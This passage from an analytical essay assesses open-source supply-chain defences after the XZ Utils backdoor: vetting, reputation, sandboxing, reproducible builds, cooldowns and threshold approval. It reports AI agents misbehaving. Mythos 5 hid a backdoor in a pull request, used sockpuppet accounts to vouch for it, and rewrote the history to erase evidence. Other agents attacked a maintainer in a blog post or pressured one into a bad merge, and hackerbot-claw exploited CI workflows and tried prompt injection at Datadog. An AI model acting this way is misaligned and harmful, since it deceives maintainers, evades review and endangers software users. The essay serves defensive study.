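AI agents weaken the requirement. If an agent cut the attacker's monthly cost to $1,000 and halved the chance of success, the attacker could afford to wait 150 months. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) discusses tools that would look for signs of real engagement, such as whether contributors explain their changes and respond to review, but notes that AI could fake these signs as easily as it produces the code.

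Reviewers seem to rely even more on their judgment of the contributor when AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom trusted AI-authored pull requests less at first. They gave more weight to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and they valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the change. Having to make that statement may make careless contributors more careful, but a liar can easily make it too.

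### New names and multiple names

A good reputation restrains people only if they mind losing it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online settings, where anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name. In their model, strangers are repeatedly paired at random, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

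Players who have to keep one name can cooperate all the time by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can come back as a newcomer, so the others have to treat every newcomer badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and they prove that once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation.

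Newcomers to open source also have to earn trust, through small patches and slow reviews. But in Friedman and Resnick's game, a player gains very little from a single betrayal and doesn't know in advance when they will leave. They note that people who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. Whoever ran Jia Tan presumably expected to abandon the name after the attack, and one successful betrayal could have been worth far more than the two years spent earning trust.

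One person can also use several names at once. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that computers on a network cannot reliably tell whether unfamiliar identities belong to different participants unless a trusted authority certifies them. The only direct test is to give every identity a task at the same time, so that one participant could not complete them all. This works only if no participant has much greater resources than the others.

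Collin had the same problem when two strangers complained about XZ Utils on the mailing list. He could have asked both to do some work in the same hour, but a small team would have passed that test, and one person with a few AI agents would pass it today.

### How much persistence and pressure reveal

Invented figures can show how such evidence adds up. Suppose one newcomer in 1,000 is hostile. Half of the hostile newcomers eventually ask for commit access, compared with 5% of the honest ones, most of whom only want to fix a bug. Outside pressure, such as strangers complaining that the project needs a new maintainer, accompanies 60% of hostile requests and 2% of honest ones.

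| Of 100,000 newcomers | Hostile | Honest | Share who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Those who seek commit access | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |
| Those who seek it, with outside pressure | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Those who seek it, without outside pressure | 20 | 4,895 | 0.4% |

In this example, someone who persists is ten times as likely to be hostile as the average newcomer, because attackers have more reason to keep going. Persistence therefore doesn't prove honesty, although 99 in 100 people who persist are honest.

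Pressure is much more informative because it is 30 times as common with hostile requests as with honest ones. But more than three-quarters of the candidates whose requests come with pressure are honest, and some may not know the people complaining on their behalf. Pressure is therefore a good reason to slow down and ask questions, but not to accuse anyone.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the result depends heavily on them. If cheap agents raised the share of hostile newcomers to five in 1,000, 60% of the requests with pressure would be hostile. But agents may also make innocent pressure more common, which would lower the hostile share. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from February 2026 in which a maintainer rejected a poor change from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. If pressure came with 10% of honest requests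 instead of 2%, the 23% in the table would drop to about 6%.

Attackers can also leave out the pressure once they know that maintainers watch for it. Doing so would weaken the attack, since the complaints probably hurried Collin's decision.

### Records and references

*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises an industry meeting where a participant argued that a single commit reveals little about its author's intent, but that all of a person's commits over time reveal more. The XZ Utils case counts against this view, because Jia Tan's full history was the best reason to trust them until the malicious commits of early 2024.

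Parts of a record can also be false. Git accepts any name and email address an author supplies, and GitHub uses the address to choose the profile shown beside a change. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) warns that attackers can use this to pass off their work as somebody else's. They can also copy a well-known project, add commits under the real maintainer's address and collect stars, GitHub's marks of approval, from fake accounts. A maintainer can avoid being fooled by most of this by asking the projects where a candidate worked instead of relying on the candidate's profile page.

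Kalu and colleagues propose ARMS, a system that would score contributors' records automatically. It would combine seven security measures, such as how serious the flaws in a contributor's code were and how long they took to fix. It would then adjust the score for how widely people use the software, how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are. Kalu and colleagues expect Jia Tan would have scored low, because the account was new and had little public history.

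That was true in October 2021, when Jia Tan only wanted to add a settings file. By the time Jia Tan had commit access, in December 2022, the account was almost two years old and Jia Tan had been contributing to several projects. The score would have been lowest when Jia Tan could do the least harm. Kalu and colleagues accept that no reputation system works against someone who deliberately builds trust over time, though they point out that such attacks take substantial resources.

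Honest beginners also have thin records. Practitioners at an earlier meeting, *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), thought that reputation could be one signal among others, but that a lack of it does not show bad intent, because new developers turn up all the time. Even a good record is now weaker evidence about any particular piece of work. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a trusted contributor may now submit a change that an AI mostly wrote.

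References have a similar weakness. A reference from a stranger is the worst kind, because the stranger may be the candidate under another name. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5 used a second account to vouch for its own malicious change. A reference from someone the project already knows rules that out, but that person may have fallen for the same con. In late 2022, for example, Collin could have sincerely given Jia Tan an excellent reference.

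### Calls, meetings and documents

A video call shows that somebody can turn up and talk. This makes it harder for an attacker to use many false identities, because each call needs a person or a convincing imitation of one. But Axios's maintainer joined a call that seemed to be full of people, and that call led him to install the malware.

Employers who hire remotely have learned that a video call proves little about who an applicant is or what they know. North Koreans apply for remote technology jobs under stolen identities, and their salaries go to the North Korean government. Zorz reports that they pay proxies to appear on camera in interviews, while the real applicant feeds the proxy answers and controls the proxy's computer.

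Meeting in person is harder and riskier for an attacker, because somebody has to travel and witnesses can describe them afterwards. An AI agent cannot attend, so a meeting would stop an attacker who runs dozens of automated identities and has no staff. Meetings did not stop the people who robbed Drift. They sent intermediaries to several conferences, and some of those intermediaries may have been duped themselves.

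Identity documents look like stronger evidence than a track record. Spence distinguishes signals, which applicants can acquire, from indices, such as age, which they can't change. A legal identity is close to an index, whereas anyone with enough time can build a record of good work. Hamer and colleagues summarised a meeting of US government agencies at which some participants said that certain organizations already check the identity of every open-source maintainer. These participants thought that without such checks, adversaries could easily use sockpuppets.

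The North Korean applicants get around this by impersonating real people and, Zorz reports, applying through those people's real LinkedIn accounts. An employer who looks up the name therefore finds a real person with a real career. After the hire, accomplices run "laptop farms", which keep the company's computers in the country where the worker claims to live.

In this scheme the identity, the career and the face on the call can all be genuine, but they don't belong to the person who does the work. An employer could probably make the scheme harder by checking them together, for example by having the new employee collect the laptop in person and show an identity document there. Employers rarely publish the applications they turned down, so it is hard to know how many false applicants ordinary checks already stop.

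*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a central authority as the only approach that could completely eliminate multiple identities. The authority would have to check people by hand or in person, and find and cancel lost or stolen identities. A volunteer project can't do either on its own. Employers have contracts, payroll and a legal reason to ask for identity papers, but some still hire North Korean applicants.

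Identity documents also don't show what a person intends. Securelist considers it possible that Jia Tan was a real contributor who came under someone else's control in early 2024. If so, a passport check in 2022 would have found a real passport.

### Vouching by people the project knows

Some projects rely on their own members to vouch for newcomers. Debian asks people who want to become developers to get their cryptographic keys signed by existing developers, who normally meet them and look at an identity document first. Each signature connects a key to a person whom a known developer has seen, but it is not evidence of that person's intentions. This check didn't help against the XZ Utils attack because Debian vets its own developers, and Jia Tan wrote software that they packaged.

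A newer tool, Vouch, requires no meeting or document. Willison's *Vouch* (2026), dated 7 February, describes it as Mitchell Hashimoto's answer to the flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. People can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and a project can "denounce" someone to block them. The names are kept in a plain text file. According to the project's own description, in Ecosyste.ms' *mitchellh/vouch* (2026), the system is experimental, Ghostty uses it, and each project decides whom to vouch for and on what grounds.

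Having somebody on the project recognise the name is probably enough to keep out junk. It is not enough against a long con, because the attacker aims to become somebody the project recognises, as Jia Tan became somebody Collin would surely have vouched for.

Douceur's paper shows that if a system accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can bring in as many more as they like. In Vouch, one person's word is enough. By default, that person can be anyone with at least GitHub's "triage" role, which lets people sort bug reports but not change code. An attacker who earned this role could vouch for all of their own sockpuppets.

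Projects can also use each other's lists, so someone trusted in one can automatically be trusted in the next. A developer called rosslazer built an index, described in *Show HN*, that collects the lists from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. The next step was to let Vouch use the index to approve contributors automatically. A project could then admit someone none of its members had ever dealt with, based on a stranger's decision about a spelling fix. An account like Kai Gritun's, with merged changes in many projects, would be well placed to benefit.

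Sharing denunciations seems more useful, because it would warn other projects about an attacker who had failed once. The attacker could return under a new name, but would have to start again without any vouches. But an unfair denunciation would spread just as easily.

There is no well-documented case of a real attacker using a long con to try to get past Vouch or Debian's key signing. Both may work reasonably well, but nobody can yet claim that they have held against a patient adversary. Vouch was also built for a different problem.

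### Searching for the next Jia Tan

Software might detect a patient attacker whom people miss. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, tested this on 1,996 people who had opened a pull request in XZ Utils or 19 similar projects, most of them small libraries that Linux systems depend on. Nealon read accounts of the XZ Utils attack, picked out what seemed unusual about Jia Tan's behaviour, and searched all 20 projects for anyone else who fitted that pattern.

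In one search, Nealon looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without a review soon after joining a project. Forty people had merged their own work without a review. Nealon kept those who first did so within 24 months of their first contribution, then removed anyone who had started more than four years ago and a few results with impossible dates. This left four people, including Jia Tan.

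The other search looked for people who had written a large share of a project's code in a short time. Jia Tan made 17.4% of the commits in XZ Utils but was present for only 12.5% of its history. Nealon set looser limits (more than 5% of the commits and less than 20% of the history), hoping to catch an attacker early. This search also returned Jia Tan and three others.

The two searches flagged five people besides Jia Tan, one of whom appeared in both. All five appeared to be legitimate. Three had email addresses at established technology companies, and another had contributed for years under an address that GitHub had not connected to their account. The person who appeared in both searches had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person. That contributor's record looked more suspicious than Jia Tan's, because they had merged their own work after two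 months, while Jia Tan had taken ten.

The search for self-merged changes could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoored release. It could not have informed the decision to grant commit access, because developers need that access to merge their own work. Collin would have learned nothing new from an alert, since he already knew his new co-maintainer was merging changes and had agreed to it. An alert might have been more useful to a Linux distribution deciding how closely to examine the next release.

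Nealon ran the search for large contributions on the finished record, so it is less clear when that search would have caught Jia Tan. Nealon also chose the criteria for both searches because they described Jia Tan, so finding Jia Tan was not much of a test, and the searches found no other attacker. An attacker who knew the rules could wait 25 months before merging anything alone.

The false alarms are fairly manageable. The search for self-merged changes flagged three innocent people out of about 2,000. At that rate, it would flag about 1,500 in a million. Nealon could clear each of the three with public information, so the searches may be worth running as a prompt for a polite question.

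Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, studied only XZ Utils, but in more detail. They collected its commits, issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025. They found that from January 2022, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file edit, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence on the code, measured by how many files and other authors their work connected to, peaked around the time of the malicious changes. Some of Jia Tan's commits came at odd hours, but so did some harmless commits.

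They also measured the tone and style of Jia Tan's writing, such as sentence length and punctuation, and used a program to sort the messages into groups. Two groups fitted best, which they took as a hint that two people might have shared the account. This is weak evidence, because one person may well write differently when announcing a release and when answering a complaint, and such a program will find groups in almost anyone's writing.

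From this, Welsh and colleagues propose a system that would map who works on which files and who talks to whom. It would select a file for close testing when someone's relationships and their influence on that file both changed beyond certain limits. They have not set the limits, which would depend on what is normal for a project. They compared Jia Tan mainly with a single honest maintainer, so the analysis doesn't show how many honest people the system would flag.

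It would probably have given a warning late, because the largest changes came in early 2024, when the attacker inserted the backdoor. A warning based on them would have come only weeks before Freund's discovery, or even after the release. A few weeks would still have been valuable, and it is sensible to use a weak signal to point testers to particular files. But a warning in 2024 would not have helped Collin decide whom to trust in 2022.

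Looking back, Przymus and Durieux found it suspicious that Jia Tan's expertise changed quickly and that Jia Tan spent so much time on the project, but the same could be true of a talented newcomer.

### What strict vetting costs honest people

Friedman and Resnick regard distrust of newcomers as a harm that everyone bears because names are easy to replace, and every check in this section adds to that harm. In the invented example, a rule against promoting anyone whose request came with outside pressure would stop 30 attackers and turn away about 100 honest people. If projects demanded identity documents instead, and one in five honest candidates left rather than provide them, the projects would lose about 1,000 honest candidates to stop at most 50 attackers. That loss might be justified for a library on nearly every Linux system, but it would be absurd for a hobby project.

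Some people have good reasons to avoid giving their names. Friedman and Resnick cite political dissidents, whistle-blowers and people with stigmatised illnesses. Participants at the government meeting called identity the antithesis of open source, where reputation takes its place. Nealon, whose searches flagged only one false persona in six, warns investigators not to assume that somebody with an alias or little online presence is malicious.

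Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise. A trusted body would give each person a single pseudonym for each community, without revealing who they are. Someone who misbehaved could not come back under a new name, and nobody could pose as several people. If XZ Utils had used this scheme, one person could not have posed as Jia Tan, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens without borrowing two other people's identities. The scheme would not have stopped three people working together.

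Kalu and colleagues expect scoring to discourage some contributors and suggest limiting it to critical projects such as the Linux kernel. They would keep the scores private and let contributors choose whether to share them. But an attacker who had carefully built a record would gladly share a good score, while an honest person who valued privacy might refuse and look worse for it.

*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes several projects that use AI agents themselves but have begun to restrict code from outside. Symfony Language Tools, for example, has switched off pull requests, and its maintainers use agents to turn well-understood bug reports into code. Refusing outside code blocks the route that Jia Tan took, but it also removes most of the evidence maintainers used to have about a person's judgment, which they gained by reviewing that person's code over many months. When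 such a project needs a new maintainer, it will have to choose among people whose code it has never reviewed.

The projects that most need help are the least able to be strict about whom they accept. Collin and Tarr had hardly anyone else to choose from. After the attack, XZ Utils found a second maintainer, whom Przymus and Durieux describe as a long-term contributor to both XZ Utils and Gentoo, a Linux distribution. An attacker could imitate that record too, but would have to start years before the job became available.

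## Checking the change and limiting what one approval grants

A patient attacker can pass every check on the person, so a project also needs defences that still work after it has trusted the wrong person. Some test the change regardless of who sent it, and others limit the harm one approval can do.

A defence stopped a real attack if people were using it at the time and it kept the attacker from their goal. If nobody was using it, the public record may still show that it would probably have stopped the attack. A defence failed if people relied on it and the attack still succeeded.

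### Reading the change

Steiner found the flaw in F-Droid's proposed search by checking the code, without having to decide whether its author was an attacker. A reader also caught the malicious pull request of July 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent bundled the malware with a working bug fix and spent 34 hours trying to get it merged, going through three versions of the malicious part as people on the thread caught each one. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the bystander who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

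Neither Steiner nor Demir had any reason to trust the author. At XZ Utils, Collin did have reason to trust Jia Tan, and reading the code did not reveal the backdoor. Collin corrected much of Jia Tan's work, but most of the backdoor looked like test data, and the step that activated it was missing from the public code.

Persistence can also wear a reviewer down. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, describes an AI agent that sent an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The team later reverted the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release. Nothing suggests that anyone meant harm, but an attacker could be just as persistent, so maintainers need to be free to close a request without winning the argument.

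AI models can also review changes. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had two models summarise the differences between a clean and a backdoored version of the XZ Utils library, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 judged correctly from either model's summaries. The smaller GPT-5 mini recognised the attack from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes harmless from its own. This is one famous case that the models may have learned about in training, so it is weak evidence that they would have caught the backdoor in February 2024.

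### Running the change in isolation

Demir began to doubt his reading of the code after two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that he was wrong. He then ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and used Claude to help evaluate it. This confirmed his first conclusion that the code was malware. Running it directly on his computer could have infected the machine.

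Software can do some of this testing routinely. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that spends ten minutes running a changed program on automatically generated inputs. Lily records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm when an input causes the new version to make a combination of requests that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not make for the same input.

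One test case was vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. Attackers had replaced its official release with one that gave control of the machine to anyone whose user name contained a certain pattern. The replacement differed from the previous release by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these down to seven for a person to read.

Kokkonis and colleagues planted known backdoors in 13 programs. Lily detected them in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. The false alarm rate was 0.2% for harmless changes and 4.3% for harmless releases. At those rates, a project that accepts 1,000 changes a year would get about two false alarms, which a volunteer could handle. A Linux distribution that checked 1,000 new releases would get about 43 false alarms.

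They conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, on vsFTPd, the similar program ProFTPD and the programming language PHP. They did not test it on XZ Utils, where the backdoor would have been harder to catch because it responded only to someone with a particular private key, which generated inputs would almost never imitate. In their sample, testing reached only about a third of the changed lines on average.

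In many projects, a trusted maintainer can also make the automatic checks skip a change. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest that the code-hosting platform run Lily, outside the maintainers' control. That would help against an attacker in the position of Jia Tan, who had already switched off part of the testing.

Running code in isolation shows only what it does during the test. The malicious code in event-stream did nothing on most machines, so someone who ran it in a sandbox without the Copay wallet would probably have seen nothing wrong.

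The build, the process that turns source code into a finished program, also needs isolation. A participant at the industry meeting that Lin and colleagues summarised said that build scripts are "where everyone has blind spots". The XZ Utils build, for example, took malicious code from test files, which the compiling step has no reason to open. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that if each step can reach only the files it needs, the backdoor never gets into the library. This restriction would probably have stopped the attack in the form it took, but an attacker who knew about it would have looked for another hiding place.

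### An outsider who can object

Freund had no role in XZ Utils, and he ended the attack by publishing what he had found. Jia Tan could not suppress the news because Freund had gone to Debian and to mailing lists that the project did not control. In contrast, the Axios attacker controlled the project's page and used it to delete users' warnings.

In July the agent could not remove Demir's comments, so it rewrote the history of its proposed change to erase the malicious code. A maintainer who later looked only at the latest version might have seen a harmless bug fix and a stranger's seemingly baseless accusations. The maintainer would have needed a record of the earlier version. Approval should also apply to one exact version, so that nobody can swap the code afterwards.

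People can also ignore an objection. Thorsten Glaser questioned the push to get XZ Utils 5.6.1 into Debian, and Debian imported that version within days. But he objected to the procedure and had no evidence that the code was malicious.

### Building from the public source

Most users install compiled programs, which they can't easily read. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so outsiders can check that a published program came from the published source. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes how an independent monitor could do this for a Linux distribution. The monitor rebuilds each changed package, compares its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) with the one the distribution published, and raises an alarm if they differ.

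For XZ Utils, the monitor's result would have depended on whether it built from the release tarball or the public repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised tarball, because everyone then gets the same compromised program. Building from the public repository would have left out the step that activated the backdoor. Of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on, only 10 used the archive that GitHub or a similar site generates directly from the public code.

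This would probably have stopped the XZ Utils attack as it was designed. The attacker could have put the missing step in the public code instead, but more people could have noticed it there.

A comparison with the public code would probably have exposed the Axios releases too, because the attacker bypassed the project's usual release process on GitHub. It would not have exposed the malware in the July pull request if the maintainer had merged it, because the malware would then have been in the public source.

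Some participants at the industry meeting saw little value in getting the same output from a build twice. They preferred provenance, a verifiable record of how a build was made. Provenance would have been enough to stop the malicious Axios release if npm or its users had insisted on it. It would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, because the record would have correctly shown that a trusted maintainer made the tarball.

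### Waiting before installing

Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period, called a cooldown, to Dependabot, a tool that automatically proposes software updates. Several package managers offer something similar.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had tried the cooldown. Seven days was the most common choice, making up 64% of the general delays that projects set.

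| Malicious release | Time until removal or public warning | Would a seven-day wait have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| arrayref and related Rust packages | Under two hours | Yes |
| Axios | Under three hours | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | Nine days | No |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days | No |
| flatmap-stream, used by event-stream | 52 days | No |

A week's wait therefore works well against an attacker who has taken over an account and will soon lose it, but much less well against a long con, in which the attacker is the maintainer and can explain away early complaints.

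A longer wait helped with XZ Utils, though nobody had designed it to stop this kind of attack. The backdoor was still mostly in the distributions' test versions when Freund found it.

Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running an affected system. If everybody waited seven days before installing a new release, users would discover nothing during that week, and the danger would only be delayed. The wait would still have some use, because automatic scanners and security companies can examine a release without installing it on important machines, but some attacks only show up in ordinary use.

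Waiting also delays fixes for flaws that criminals may already be exploiting, so a sensible rule lets urgent security fixes through sooner. An attacker could then call a malicious release an urgent fix, much as Jia Tan described 5.6.1 as a bug fix. Tanaka and colleagues measured how many projects use cooldowns, but not how many attacks cooldowns prevent.

### A second person for each release

Axios had other maintainers, but its lead maintainer's account could publish a release without them. If npm had held the release until a colleague approved it from a different computer, the colleague would have seen an unfamiliar dependency in a release nobody had discussed. The attacker could have used the stolen account to ask for a quick approval, but requiring a second approval would probably still have stopped the attack.

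At XZ Utils, the second person would have been Collin, who might have caught the altered file or might have accepted an innocent explanation from a co-maintainer he trusted. Tarr had no second person to ask about his old packages.

### The arithmetic of threshold approval

Threshold approval extends the idea to larger groups. Suppose an organization has n signers, and an attacker deceives each of them independently with probability p. The probability of deceiving at least k is

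P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. With five signers and p = 0.1, the chance of deceiving exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. Adding the small chances of deceiving four or five gives about 0.9%. If two approvals are enough, the total rises to about 8.1%. On these assumptions, Drift made a successful con nearly ten times as likely when it lowered its threshold from three to two.

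The assumption of independence is doubtful because signers on one team often rely on the same colleague or software to learn what they are approving, so one false story can deceive them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this happens, and that otherwise the attacker has to deceive each signer separately. The separate chances below are lower than before, so that each signer's overall chance of being deceived is still 10%.

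| Approvals needed, out of five | Signers deceived independently | With a 5% chance of one shared con |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

With a shared con, the attacker's chance of success never falls below 5%, however many approvals the organization requires. Drift's lower threshold would then have made the attacker only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. To get the protection shown in the middle column, signers would have to check a transaction on separate devices, with different software, and confirm the reason for it with different people.

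Approvals that never expire weaken a threshold as well. Suppose the attacker gets a new 10% chance of deceiving each of the five signers every month for six months. If approvals expire at the end of each month, the attacker must deceive three signers in the same month, and has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once. If the attacker can save approvals, each signer has a 47% chance of giving one within the six months, and the attacker has about a 44% chance of collecting at least three.

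Drift's attacker saved approvals for later use. Normal signature expiry would probably have stopped the theft, or at least made it much riskier to attempt.

### Datadog and the automated attacker

In early 2026 an attacker tested several of these limits at Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software. Between 27 February and 2 March, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, opened 16 pull requests and two issues in open-source projects at six organizations, looking for automated workflows that would run an attacker's commands. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack on their company.

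Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and screens them with BewAIre, which uses language models to classify each change as benign or malicious. The attacker, hackerbot-claw, opened its first pull request there on 27 February. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds later, but a vulnerable workflow had already run the attacker's command, which failed. Eighteen minutes later the attacker tried again in a new pull request, and BewAIre flagged that one too. This time the command worked, and the attacker added a branch containing a harmless commit to Datadog's repository.

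The AI review detected the attack but did not stop it, and Datadog's other rules contained it. Nobody could change the main branch without a pull request, and workflows could not create or approve pull requests. The attacker also could not alter the labels that mark releases, and the workflow exposed no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix for the vulnerable workflow about 11 hours after the first attempt.

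The attacker also tried prompt injection against a workflow in which Claude sorts incoming bug reports. Claude noticed the attempts and carried on sorting. Hamsen and colleagues consider this insufficient protection, citing a test in which an attacker allowed 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. They advise giving a model only the tools it needs and treating its output as untrusted.

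Datadog is describing its own system, and its account gives no figures for false alarms or for attacks that BewAIre missed. The attacker, hackerbot-claw, was also crude and put its own name in the text it tried to plant. The case is good evidence that strict permissions can contain a break-in, but it doesn't show that AI review would catch a subtle change from someone who had been a colleague for two years.

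### Limits on an agent's authority

The same limits can apply to an AI agent, but few of them have faced a real attacker in that setting.

The evidence is strongest for narrow permissions, which held at Datadog against an attacker who was already running commands. Binance seems to have suffered from not having them. Teams should enforce these limits outside the tool. For example, if an email tool is allowed to write only to customers who have written first, a separate mail server can refuse any other address. That would have blocked the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, whereas the attacker would have controlled any rule inside the package.

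Nobody has reported a case in which an expiring permission stopped an attack through an agent, so the argument for expiry rests on Drift. A time limit is also not enough by itself, because a tool can change before the approval expires. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses a demonstration from January 2026 in which an agent's add-on loads another package each time it runs. That package is harmless or does not exist yet when the add-on is reviewed. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the add-on installs it without any change to the add-on's own files. Tying the approval to exact versions of everything the add-on loads would prevent this and take almost no extra work.

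Some actions, such as sending money or publishing a release, are hard to reverse and deserve a separate approval, preferably with a delay like the one Drift removed. The separate approval helps only if the person reads the request. At Datadog, the rule that protected the main branch held against a real attacker, but there is no comparable test of an agent that must ask before it moves money.

The approver also needs a display that the requester cannot alter, which Drift's signers apparently lacked. Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen from trusted records that reduced mistakes among volunteers, but no adversary has tried to defeat it in practice.

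### How the practices did

| Practice | Verdict | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the change | Stopped a real attack | The July 2026 pull request, though it failed at XZ Utils |
| Running the change in isolation | Helped to stop a real attack | The July 2026 pull request |
| An outsider's public objection | Stopped a real attack | XZ Utils, after the release |
| Isolating the steps of a build | Would probably have stopped one | XZ Utils |
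| Building from public source and comparing | Would probably have stopped one | XZ Utils |
| A seven-day wait | Would probably have stopped one for those who used it | Axios, but not XZ Utils |
| A second person for each release | Would probably have stopped one | Axios |
| Threshold approval | Failed | Drift |
| AI review of changes | Detected a real attack but did not stop it | Datadog |
| Narrow permissions | Contained a real attack | Datadog |
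| Approvals that expire | Would probably have stopped one | Drift |
| A delay before irreversible acts | Would probably have stopped one | Drift |
| A display the requester cannot alter | Not tested against an adversary | Hossain and colleagues' experiment |

### Who has the time

The main objection is that volunteers cannot do all this. In a blog post, *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes far more security reports than ever before, many with AI-generated fixes. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes the same strain. Its author is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project now requires new code to come from a human who can show that they understand it.

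Other projects have begun to restrict outsiders. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the download tool curl has stopped paying for reports of security flaws, and that GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the number of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, since the malicious XZ Utils releases came from an account that the project already trusted. Chiang thinks projects lack the capacity to review code and manage permissions. Turning away junk may free some of that capacity, but if a project also closes its discussions, it turns away people like Demir too.

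Others can share the work with maintainers. Users can wait a week before updating, Linux distributions can build from public source, and a site such as GitHub could run a tool like Lily on every project it hosts. For a maintainer working alone, these measures are probably more realistic than finding a second person for each release.

Funding can cover some of the rest. Datadog, for example, supports GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. Funding would have given Collin more time, but it is harder to buy the other thing he needed, which was a colleague with the right skills and a lasting interest.

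Foundations can supply people as well as money. At the government meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarised, participants praised Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, for its work with Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data tasks. The work involved auditing the packages Airflow depends on and finding or creating alternatives where necessary. But a foundation can't force volunteers to accept help, and the participants acknowledged that some small projects may not want to adopt new security practices.

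Sharing reviews would avoid repeated work. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites research finding that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on XZ Utils directly or indirectly. One good review of XZ Utils could therefore protect many users. The paper proposes collections of software modules that people have reviewed and certified, from which developers and AI agents would assemble programs. Nobody has tested the proposal against an attacker. Every program built from these modules would rely on the certifiers' judgment, so an attacker would have a strong reason to spend years winning their trust.
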